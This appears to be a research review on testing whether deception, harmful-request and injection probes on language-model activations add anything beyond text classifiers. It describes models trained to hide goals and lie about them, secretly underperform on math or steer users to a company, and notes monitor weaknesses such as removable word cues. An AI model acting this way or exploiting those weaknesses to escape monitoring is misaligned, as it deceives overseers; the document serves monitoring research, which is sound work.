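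*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) compares deleting an empty reasoning block from the prompt with blocking the response's attention to it. Blocking could not affect the prediction of the first response token, because the model makes that prediction at the block's last token. Yet predictions with and without reasoning mode differed most for the first response token, by 17 to 20 nats (a unit for the difference between two sets of probabilities), compared with 0.02 to 0.03 nats per token afterward.

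Blocking can also disturb the model in ways unrelated to the missing information. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) keeps the first token visible so that the model still works fairly normally. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) adds controls that block other connections in the same layers. A drop in a probe's score is more convincing if blocking a similar number of irrelevant connections doesn't cause a similar drop.

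As with text classifiers, a partial-input test requires training a new probe after any of these changes. *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026) instead blocks attention and applies the existing probes, which tests whether they depend on the blocked information.

### One statement, two instructions

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained probes on two kinds of data, simple roleplaying scenarios and pairs of contrasting instructions. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the instruction-pair method in detail:

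1. Take a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth."
2. Write two system prompts, which are instructions that come before the conversation. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other says "deceptive" instead of "honest".
3. Insert the same statement as the model's response after each system prompt.
4. Collect the activations at the response tokens, leaving out the last five.
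5. Train a logistic regression to predict which system prompt came first.

Natarajan and colleagues drop the last five tokens so that the probe can't learn whether the statement turns out to be true. After "The blue whale is the", the model could still produce "largest" or "smallest". But every remaining token comes after the system prompt, so its activations can still encode the word "honest" or "deceptive" from that prompt.

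Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, use the same design with 306 true facts. In their printed example, the probe gets activations from 7 of the conversation's 56 tokens. They exclude the system prompt from the probe's input because it contains the label, which would make detection trivial. The probe therefore can't use activations at the word "deceptive", but it can still use information that attention has carried from that word to the response. They rely on the same mechanism to detect sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim), noting that attention lets a probe read the reply in the context of the claim.

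The text baselines for instruction pairs follow from the design, without an experiment. Each response appears once in each class, so a response-only text classifier has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A classifier given the system prompts can score 1.0 by looking for one word. The table compares text classifier scores for this design with those for two test sets that Bajwa and Poesio use.

| Dataset | What differs within a pair | AUROC from the response alone | AUROC from the system prompt alone |
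|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction pairs | The instruction to be honest or deceptive | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| AI Liar | The situation that the system prompt describes | 0.5 | Not fixed by the design |
| Roleplaying | The answer | Not fixed by the design | 0.5 |

AI Liar has 27 scenarios, each with an honest and a deceptive version. The question and answer are identical in both, so only the information in the system prompt makes the answer a lie. Roleplaying has 371 scenarios, each of which gives a character a reason to lie and has one honest and one deceptive answer. A probe that separates the Roleplaying answers must be using the response, because both classes have the same prompts, whereas a probe that separates instruction pairs may be using only the instruction.

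### High scores and deception-related text

The strongest evidence for these probes comes from tests on other data. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested theirs on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in more realistic situations, such as hiding insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. The probe separated honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses unrelated to deception, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones. They still considered current performance insufficient for a robust defense.

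*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced the probe at layer 22 of the same model and checked it on the Roleplaying data. So the probes learn something that carries over to situations without the original pair of instructions, but it may not be deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, quoted in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), caution that the probe's score depends partly on whether the scenario is related to deception, not only on whether the response is deceptive. A false-positive rate measured on ordinary chat doesn't test for this, because few ordinary conversations relate to deception. Honest answers in situations that invite lying are a harder test.

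Natarajan and colleagues found failures of that kind. Their baseline probe, on the smaller model Gemma 2 9B, flagged harmless fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer by a model playing a Boeing spokesperson with instructions to protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. On one set of questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, the probe's AUROC was 0.374, which is worse than chance and means it tended to score honest answers above deceptive ones.

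They also trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of response tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of tokens explained only 0.6%. One token choice used only the chat format's markers, without any words from the statement. We would expect these results if information about the instruction is available throughout the response.

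Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive. The variance results are also consistent with probes that detect the instruction, since changing the instruction changes the intent too. It is unclear what intent would mean in the training examples, because the researchers insert the statement rather than having the model write it.

*AgentDecept* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about inferring intent. It ran transcripts of Gemini-based agents through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on the second model's activations. A probe for falsified claims reached an AUROC of 0.979, although its true-positive rate was only 56.8% at a 2% false-positive rate. The second model had not written the false claims, so its activations could reflect only its processing of the text. A probe can evidently detect deception in a transcript without access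 to the internal state of the model that produced it.

### Separating instructions when nothing is false

Jayabahu's September 2026 control removes lying from the data. In the underlying game, a system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. For the control, Jayabahu inserted responses that didn't state any value, so none could be a lie. The probes used the average activation over all but the last five response tokens and learned to predict whether the instruction was honest or deceptive.

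In two model families, the probes separated the instructions with an AUROC of 0.989 to 1.000. This score is somewhat inflated because every test example came from a game episode that also appeared in the training data. When Jayabahu held out whole episodes and wordings of the instructions, the AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.95. The probes in this stricter test also had fewer training examples (1,260 instead of 2,100) and fewer wordings (three instead of five), so the overlap may not explain the whole drop. The AUROC for detecting lies is undefined here because there are no lies to rank above the honest responses.

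A probe can therefore score high on instruction pairs without detecting lies. The control uses Jayabahu's own game and responses, so it doesn't show that the probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues works this way. Their results on insider trading and deliberate underperformance still need an explanation.

When a model writes its own answers, a developer can measure how well the instruction label stands in for lying. In situations where the deceptive instruction calls for a lie, the two labels agree at a rate of

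$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\big]$$

where $d_{\text{honest}}$ and $d_{\text{deceptive}}$ are the shares of answers that are lies under each instruction. The formula assumes that each instruction applies to half of the examples and that every answer is either true or false. Jayabahu measured these rates for several models and wordings:

| Model and deceptive instruction | Lies under the honest instruction | Lies under the deceptive instruction | Agreement |
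|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, standard wording | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, standard wording | 11.8% | 68.8% | 78.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, hint only | 0% | 3.8% | 51.9% |

In the first row, the two labels are identical, so no test on the same data can show whether a probe detects the instruction or the lie. In the second row, about a fifth of the examples could help distinguish the two possibilities. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) labels instructed examples by their system prompt and spontaneous ones by judging the response.

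Jayabahu also tested probes within the deceptive instruction, where only some answers were lies. All these examples have the same instruction label, so a probe must use something else to rank them correctly. Only two of five held-out wordings had at least 25 answers of each kind. The AUROC was 0.607 for one and 0.080 for the other, so the second probe ranked nearly all the honest answers above the lies. Two results are too few to estimate how such probes usually perform, but both are far below the nearly perfect scores for separating instructions.

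### How a previous turn changes the score

The October 2026 study *Telling FIBS* tested how much an earlier exchange affects scores taken from later tokens. The researchers used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. A denial was a lie if the model had the goal in question and honest if it didn't. After each denial, they added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and an answer, then applied the probe to both.

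They then repeated the test with an extra exchange before the question about the goal, in which the model showed its hidden behavior. For example, one model secretly underperforms on math questions, so its extra exchange contained a math question and the model's poor answer. That model's AUROC rose from 0.626 to 0.927. AUROC also rose for the other seven models, although three of the gains were small relative to the statistical uncertainty and one model was already at 0.997. The probe used no activations from the added exchange, so the exchange could affect its scores only through later tokens.

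The researchers suggest that the math model may not believe it has a hidden goal until the conversation includes an example. Alternatively, the example may turn the denial into an ordinary contradiction, because nothing else in the conversation shows that the model underperforms. The probe may then be detecting a conflict between the denial and the earlier text, which is close to what it learned to detect in training.

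The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the added exchange, because the models wrote new denials for it. The exchanges also differed by class, with lies following tasks related to the model's own hidden goal and honest denials following tasks related to other goals. A classifier given only the previous turn could therefore do well by learning which topics went with which label.

The scoring method makes topic a less likely explanation for the result. The researchers inserted both "Yes" and "No" as answers to the final question and subtracted one probe score from the other. If a topic raised both scores equally, the difference would stay the same. They also had not trained the probe on these denials, so it could not have learned their topics from them. A cleaner test would put the same denial after several different exchanges and score each version.

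### When a monitor should use the context

A deception probe should still have access to the prompt, because the same words can be honest in one situation and a lie in another, as in AI Liar. The probe needs to compare the model's response with what the model has been told or otherwise believes. Activations at the response tokens are a natural place to look because they can combine information about both.

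*Telling FIBS* deliberately includes in its training data 39,250 stock answers, such as "Yes" after "Did you answer accurately?", whose labels depend entirely on the context. A probe can't learn those labels from the wording of the answer, so it has to use the context.

One of the eight models shows why removing the context would make a monitor worse. This model steers questions about computer chips toward Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company, when the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer, but behaves normally for a free-tier user. The two system prompts differ only in the line that gives the customer's tier. At a threshold that allowed at most 2% false alarms on honest denials, the probe flagged 94% of the model's denials of the Bird Labs goal to enterprise users and 2% of those to free users. If the hidden goal is inactive for free users, as the researchers suggest,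 the denials to free users are essentially true, and the probe is right to treat the two groups differently.

The tier line alone can't explain the result for enterprise users, because honest denials of other goals followed the same line and the probe still separated them from the false denials, with an AUROC of 0.997. Deleting the system prompt would remove the information that determines whether the model is lying.

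In many cases, therefore, the error is in how researchers describe the result. A probe that uses activations from a full conversation does not detect deception "from the response alone", however few response tokens it uses. For instruction pairs, researchers can accurately say that the probe separates responses that follow honest and deceptive instructions, but this leaves open whether it detects lies. They can test that directly with honest and deceptive answers to the same prompt, as in Roleplaying, or with cases in which a model tells the truth despite an instruction to lie.

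## Measuring what activations add to a partial input

A probe and a prompt-only classifier can have similar AUROCs even when the activations add substantial information to the prompt. If the classifier's AUROC is 0.85 and the probe's is 0.87, for example, the probe may still catch many conversations that the classifier misses, while missing nearly as many that the classifier catches. To measure what the activations add, a researcher has to train a classifier on the partial input and the activations together, then compare it with a classifier trained on the partial input alone.

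### Why subtracting scores misleads

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with parts of speech. Most words have only one likely part of speech, but a few are ambiguous, such as "run", which can be a noun or a verb. If activations encoded only the part of speech of the ambiguous words, a probe on them would do worse than a classifier that gets only the word, because ambiguous words are rare. Subtracting the classifier's score from the probe's would give a negative number, even though the activations contain exactly the information that the word lacks.

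Their alternative, conditional probing, trains two classifiers. One gets a baseline input $B$ and the activations $A$. The other gets $B$ and a row of zeros in place of the activations. The gain is

$$\text{gain} = L(B) - L(B, A)$$

where $L$ is the average loss on test examples. A common choice is the logarithmic loss, which is $-\log_2 p$ for an example if the classifier gave the correct label a probability of $p$. A probability of one half costs 1 bit, a quarter costs 2 bits, and certainty in the correct label costs nothing.

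Here is an invented case in which $B$ is the text of the prompt:

| Input to the classifier | Average loss in bits |
|---|---|
| Prompt text | 0.45 |
| Activations | 0.40 |
| Prompt text and activations | 0.25 |

Subtraction gives 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05 bits, which makes the activations seem to add little. The conditional gain is 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20 bits, four times as much. The two numbers differ because adding the prompt text to the activations also lowers the loss, from 0.40 to 0.25, a gain of 0.15 bits. Subtraction gives only the difference between the two gains, 0.20 − 0.15. If the activations alone had a loss of 0.60 and the other two losses stayed the same, subtraction would give −0.15 bits, but the conditional gain would still be 0.20.

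The gain from adding activations can be negative, because a classifier with thousands of inputs and a few hundred training examples may fit noise. In principle, a classifier can always match the partial-input baseline by not using the activations, so a negative gain is a sign of overfitting, not evidence that the activations are useless.

Using conditional probing, Hewitt and colleagues showed that information about parts of speech that came from context remained in RoBERTa's later layers, and only the information already available from the word itself faded. Subtraction gave a different result, suggesting that information about parts of speech faded in those layers.

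### Which baseline to condition on

A language model computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain any information about the label that the full text lacks. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to encryption. In the usual mathematical sense, an encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the readable version, but only the readable version is useful to someone without the key. They therefore measure information relative to a chosen family of classifiers $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear ones:

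$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[R](Y)\big]$$

This is the lowest average loss that any classifier in the family can reach when it predicts the label $Y$ from the input $R$. The conditional gain estimates how much this loss falls when the activations are added to the baseline input. If the baseline is the full text, a gain means that the model has put information into a form that these classifiers can use. If the baseline is only part of the text, the gain may also come from information in the missing text.

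| Baseline | Activations from | What a gain could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata, such as length and position | The whole conversation | Any of the content, including harm, topic, wording and signs of the data source |
| Prompt text | Prompt tokens | The model's processing of the prompt, including signs of how it will reply |
| Prompt text | Response tokens | The same, and the response itself |
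| Response text | Response tokens | The model's processing of the response, and the prompt |
| Prompt and response text | Either | The model's processing of text that the baseline already contains |

The fourth row is the easiest to misread, because a probe on response tokens can beat a response-only text classifier just by using prompt information that attention has carried into those tokens' activations. For injection probes, the natural first baseline is the conversation statistics that Kale and Vishwanath used, since a probe that adds nothing beyond position and length isn't detecting injections.

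The size of a gain also depends on how much gain was possible. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the baseline's best possible score the floor and the full input's best possible score the ceiling. The gap between them is the headroom. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, a task for which both limits can be calculated exactly. On noisier test data, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, measured as a share of variance explained, while the headroom fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The activations supplied about 95% of the headroom both times, so the smaller gain is not evidence that the model's representation got worse.

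Nobody can calculate the ceiling for real conversations, and Garg sets it to a perfect score for published language-model probes. The comparison is still useful, because an improvement of 0.05 is modest if the text classifier scored 0.70 but closes most of the gap to a perfect score if it scored 0.94. For an interaction label, part of the floor is legitimate, because the prompt alone predicts the label even in a dataset without artifacts.

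### Equal scores, different errors

A simpler count works for any two methods that give right or wrong answers. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, write the difference between two accuracies as

$$\text{accuracy}_1 - \text{accuracy}_2 = G - L$$

where $G$ (gains) is the share of examples that only the first method gets right, and $L$ (losses) is the share that only the second gets right. Examples that both get right or both get wrong cancel out.

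They applied this to tests in which a language model reads the log of an AI agent's failed run and has to find the step that caused the failure. One method was GPT-4.1, which saw every step so far, and the other was a classifier that saw only the current step, as word counts with extra weight on rare words (TF-IDF). Each found the right step in 82 of 163 failures, but only 36 of those were the same failures. Each method was right on 46 that the other got wrong, and both were wrong on 35.

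There were two kinds of failure, which explains much of the disagreement. In 108 runs, the benchmark's developers had injected an error, and in 55 the agent had made its own. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The probe is a linear classifier on the activations of Qwen3-8B, which had processed every step so far.

| Method | All failures | Natural errors | Injected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
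| Probe | 62.0 | 30.9 | 77.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.7 | 54.5 | 63.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3 | 54.5 | 48.1 |
| Word classifier, current step only | 50.3 | 20.0 | 65.7 |

The probe came first overall, getting 101 failures right to DeepSeek V4 Pro's 99. That lead came entirely from cases that a rule of always choosing the fourth step also got right. On the other 121 failures, the probe and DeepSeek V4 Pro were each right 70 times. The probe was also much weaker than either language model on natural errors, which are the ones that matter in use. It would have ranked below DeepSeek V4 Pro if injected errors had made up less than 63% of the test instead of 66%.

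The count also shows how uncertain a tie is. With 46 gains and 46 losses among 163 examples, the 95% margin of error on the difference is roughly 12 percentage points. With five gains and five losses, it would be about 4 points.

For a safety probe, a developer can make the same count after setting the probe and the text classifier to the same false-positive rate. Some disagreement is likely even if the activations add nothing, because any two imperfect classifiers make some different mistakes. To estimate how many gains arise this way, the developer can train a second text classifier on a different sample and count its gains over the first.

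### What a fair comparison requires

The probe and the text classifier need the same training and test examples, and the classifier's text has to end at the point where the probe's activation comes from. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which predicts later events in a story, cuts the text at that exact character. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that probes barely beat a word classifier before a model had reasoned about a decision, but clearly beat it afterward. The word classifier had only the prompt both times, while the later activations' context also included the written reasoning. A text classifier with access to that reasoning might have improved too.

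The probe and the text monitors also have to be compared on the same examples. *Telling FIBS* ran its text monitors on only about every fourth step of the BashArena runs to save money, so it also compared them with the probe on just those steps. The probe still had the higher AUROC.

Capacity is harder to equalize. A word classifier learns how each word relates to the label from the training examples alone, while a probe starts from activations that reflect everything the language model learned in pretraining. The word classifier therefore depends more on the number of labels. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier for toxic text had an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labeled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000. A classifier on text embeddings, the vectors a separate language model produces to summarize a text, is a closer match for a probe. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* uses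 embeddings with 3,072 numbers to approach the size of the activations. It also points out that beating particular text classifiers doesn't show that the text lacks the information. Researchers should therefore state which text classifier they used, how large it was and how many labeled examples it was trained on.

Running the same language model on the partial text gives an even closer match. Suppose a text classifier on the reply has an AUROC of 0.70. A new probe reaches 0.78 when the model processes the reply alone, and another reaches 0.90 on the same reply tokens in the full conversation. The gain from 0.70 to 0.78 reflects the model's processing of the reply. Most of the remaining gain comes from the request, although some may arise because a reply without a request is an unusual input. Without the 0.78 result, the researcher couldn't separate the effect of processing the reply from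 the effect of adding the request.

Choosing the best layer on the test set favors the probe. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested whether activations just before a model's answer predict what kind of answer it will give. Kazei took each probe's score from the best of 29 layers and compared it with the best of four baselines that used only facts about the question, such as its wording or subject. Because the probe had 29 chances to score well and the baselines had four, a small lead for the probe would be likely even if the activations added nothing. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe led by 7.4 points in telling upcoming refusals from wrong answers, but its 2.4-point lead in predicting whether an answer would be correct was within the noise. *Why2Speak* avoids this bias by choosing the layer using only the training data.

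Confidence intervals should account for pairs and groups of related examples, such as an attack and its clean twin or several runs of one task, because these aren't independent. Xu and Gao grouped records by task, drew whole groups at random 10,000 times, and scored both methods on each draw. Using the same draw for both matters because some draws are harder for both methods.

### Word counts on safety data

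Wang and colleagues compared their probes for harmful requests with naive Bayes classifiers that counted words or short word sequences. On the same training and test splits, naive Bayes was 84% to 100% accurate, and above 95% for most pairs of datasets. The probes were more than 98% accurate. If word counts are 95% accurate, a probe can correct at most one prompt in 20, so this test could never have shown that activations add much. The test also doesn't show that the probes relied on words. The harmless rewrites of harmful prompts, such as the one about making bread, are better evidence that they did.

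Other safety datasets also leave little room for activations to improve on a text classifier. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* reports that word classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreak detection. Garg looked at published probes that infer a chatbot user's age, gender, education and economic status. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate, while classifiers that counted short sequences of words or characters in the conversation were 92% to 98% accurate. A language model playing the users had written the conversations to reveal these attributes, so the scores can't show whether the chatbot represents them.

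Testing on a different dataset can reveal a difference between text classifiers and probes. In another of Garg's comparisons, text classifiers were 97% to 99% accurate at judging true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger. A text classifier trained on these statements was 49% accurate when tested on translations from Spanish to English, no better than guessing, while published probes trained and tested in the same way were 97% accurate.

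McKenzie and colleagues found that probes clearly beat word-based classifiers at detecting high-stakes conversations. GPT-4o wrote their training data and at first relied too much on particular words, so they removed the examples with the most telltale ones. A word-counting classifier could still label the training data with 88.9% accuracy, because words such as "crisis" and "emergency" indicated high stakes, and "minor" and "whiskers" indicated low stakes. They then tested on six outside datasets, including medical notes and chatbot conversations. Their attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, averaged an AUROC of 0.916, far above their best word classifier.

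The probe still relied partly on the word cues. It flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through the "emergency exit doors", and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency".

The probe's advantage over word counts also doesn't mean that the activations held something the text did not. Llama-3.3-70B, the model whose activations the probe used, averaged 0.929 when McKenzie and colleagues asked it whether each conversation was high-stakes. But averaging the probe's score with that of a weaker text monitor often gave better results than either alone. This test resembles conditional probing, and its results suggest that the probe and the text monitors made partly different errors.

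### XSTest and OR-Bench

The most informative comparison for harmful requests uses prompts that are hard to classify by counting words. XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, written so that the same alarming words appear in both. For example, a question about killing a Python process has a counterpart about killing a person. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) divided the prompts into eight groups, keeping each safe type with its unsafe counterpart, and tested on one group at a time after training on the other seven. The best text classifier, which counted sequences of three to five characters, had an AUROC of 0.728, compared with 0.679 for single words and 0.508 for prompt length. The probes scored higher in all eight groups for all four language models.

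Tsatsos then trained the probes and the text classifier on all of XSTest and tested them on OR-Bench, which other researchers built. The test used 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. The last column gives the share of the harmless prompts that each probe flagged at its default threshold.

| Classifier | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
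| Probe on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |
| Best text classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | – |

The probes' lead shrank from 0.15–0.20 on XSTest to 0.03–0.20 on OR-Bench. For Llama, the two confidence intervals on OR-Bench overlapped. The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, such as a request for tips on staying healthy, so they weren't flagging everything unfamiliar. They seem to respond partly to whether a prompt sounds harmful.

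The XSTest result is good evidence that activations give a linear classifier information beyond word choice. It is weaker evidence that this information is about harm, because the text classifiers had no pretraining and learned from only 450 prompts. A classifier on text embeddings might have closed some of the gap. Tsatsos also subtracts one AUROC from the other, which doesn't show how much better the probe and the text classifier would do together than alone. The OR-Bench labels are also limited because they come from automated moderation.

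### Deception monitors with and without internal access

Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025), in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, measure a probe's value with a method that resembles conditional probing. They compare a monitor that gets only the text with one that also gets the probe's score for each token, and call the improvement the black-to-white boost. They found "weak but encouraging" boosts from existing deception probes. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reviews this and related work, and notes that internal access has helped less than researchers hoped wherever the transcript already determines the answer.

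The research group EleutherAI reached a similar conclusion after Aletheia's Quest, a July 2026 lie-detection competition in which 19 teams submitted detectors. The group's text-based detector used a small language model as a judge, which answered the user's question itself, broke the suspect model's reply into separate factual claims, and then assessed whether the reply was deceptive. It averaged an AUROC of 0.926 across three model families and two datasets. With access to the suspect model's internals, the average was 0.945, and the score rose in five of the six combinations of model family and dataset. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest replies, rose more, from 83% to 89%.

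Little of this improvement can be credited to probes. The version with internal access also prompted the suspect model to say whether its reply had been honest, and used the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". It used a linear probe only when the conversation involved tools and the judge had found no factual claim to check. EleutherAI was cautious about probes because each of the five it tested on a wider set of data scored significantly below chance on at least one unfamiliar dataset, where it tended to rate honest replies as more deceptive than deceptive ones.

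A second experiment shows how much a judge can infer from text. EleutherAI found 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired each with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The reply is false for the first group and true for the second. A response-only classifier can't beat chance, and the questions don't state what Gemma knows. Yet three judges from different model families had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Whether the judge could answer the question was a better predictor, with an AUROC of about 0.82, because language models tend to know the same facts.

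A score of 0.80 on these conversations would therefore not have shown that a probe had access to Gemma's private knowledge. A deception probe should be compared with a capable language model given the same conversation, since word counts are too weak a baseline.

### What the monitor is for

A developer who needs a filter can accept a probe that relies on a shortcut if the shortcut is stable. Suppose most abusive requests to a service come from one automated tool with a distinctive template. A probe that recognizes the template will send those requests to a second check until the tool changes. The developer needs to know how many more harmful conversations the probe catches than a text classifier at the same false-positive rate, and what each method costs to run. If the two catch the same conversations, the text classifier may be the better choice because it doesn't need access to activations.

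AUROC isn't enough for this decision. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) describes a deployed classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 that caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. Thresholds also need checking on new data. When Tsatsos set each probe's threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. A cue that users can easily remove, such as a particular phrase, isn't stable against anyone trying to evade the filter.

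A claim that a model represents harmful intent requires stronger evidence. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature* found a direction in the activations that separated harmful from harmless prompts in each of 12 models, using only 100 labeled examples per class. It cautions that such a direction does not isolate a unique feature of the model's computation. The direction could also reflect topic, tone or the likelihood of a refusal. The labels are another obstacle because they usually describe the request rather than the purpose of the person who made it, and a nurse and a poisoner can ask the same question about a lethal dose.

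To support the claim, a researcher would need examples in which the request stays the same and only the context reveals the purpose, with telltale words balanced between the two classes. Adding the activations would then have to improve the predictions of a strong text classifier that is given the same context. Even that would show only that the information is available in the activations. To find out whether the model uses it, the researcher would have to change the activations and check whether the model's behavior changes.
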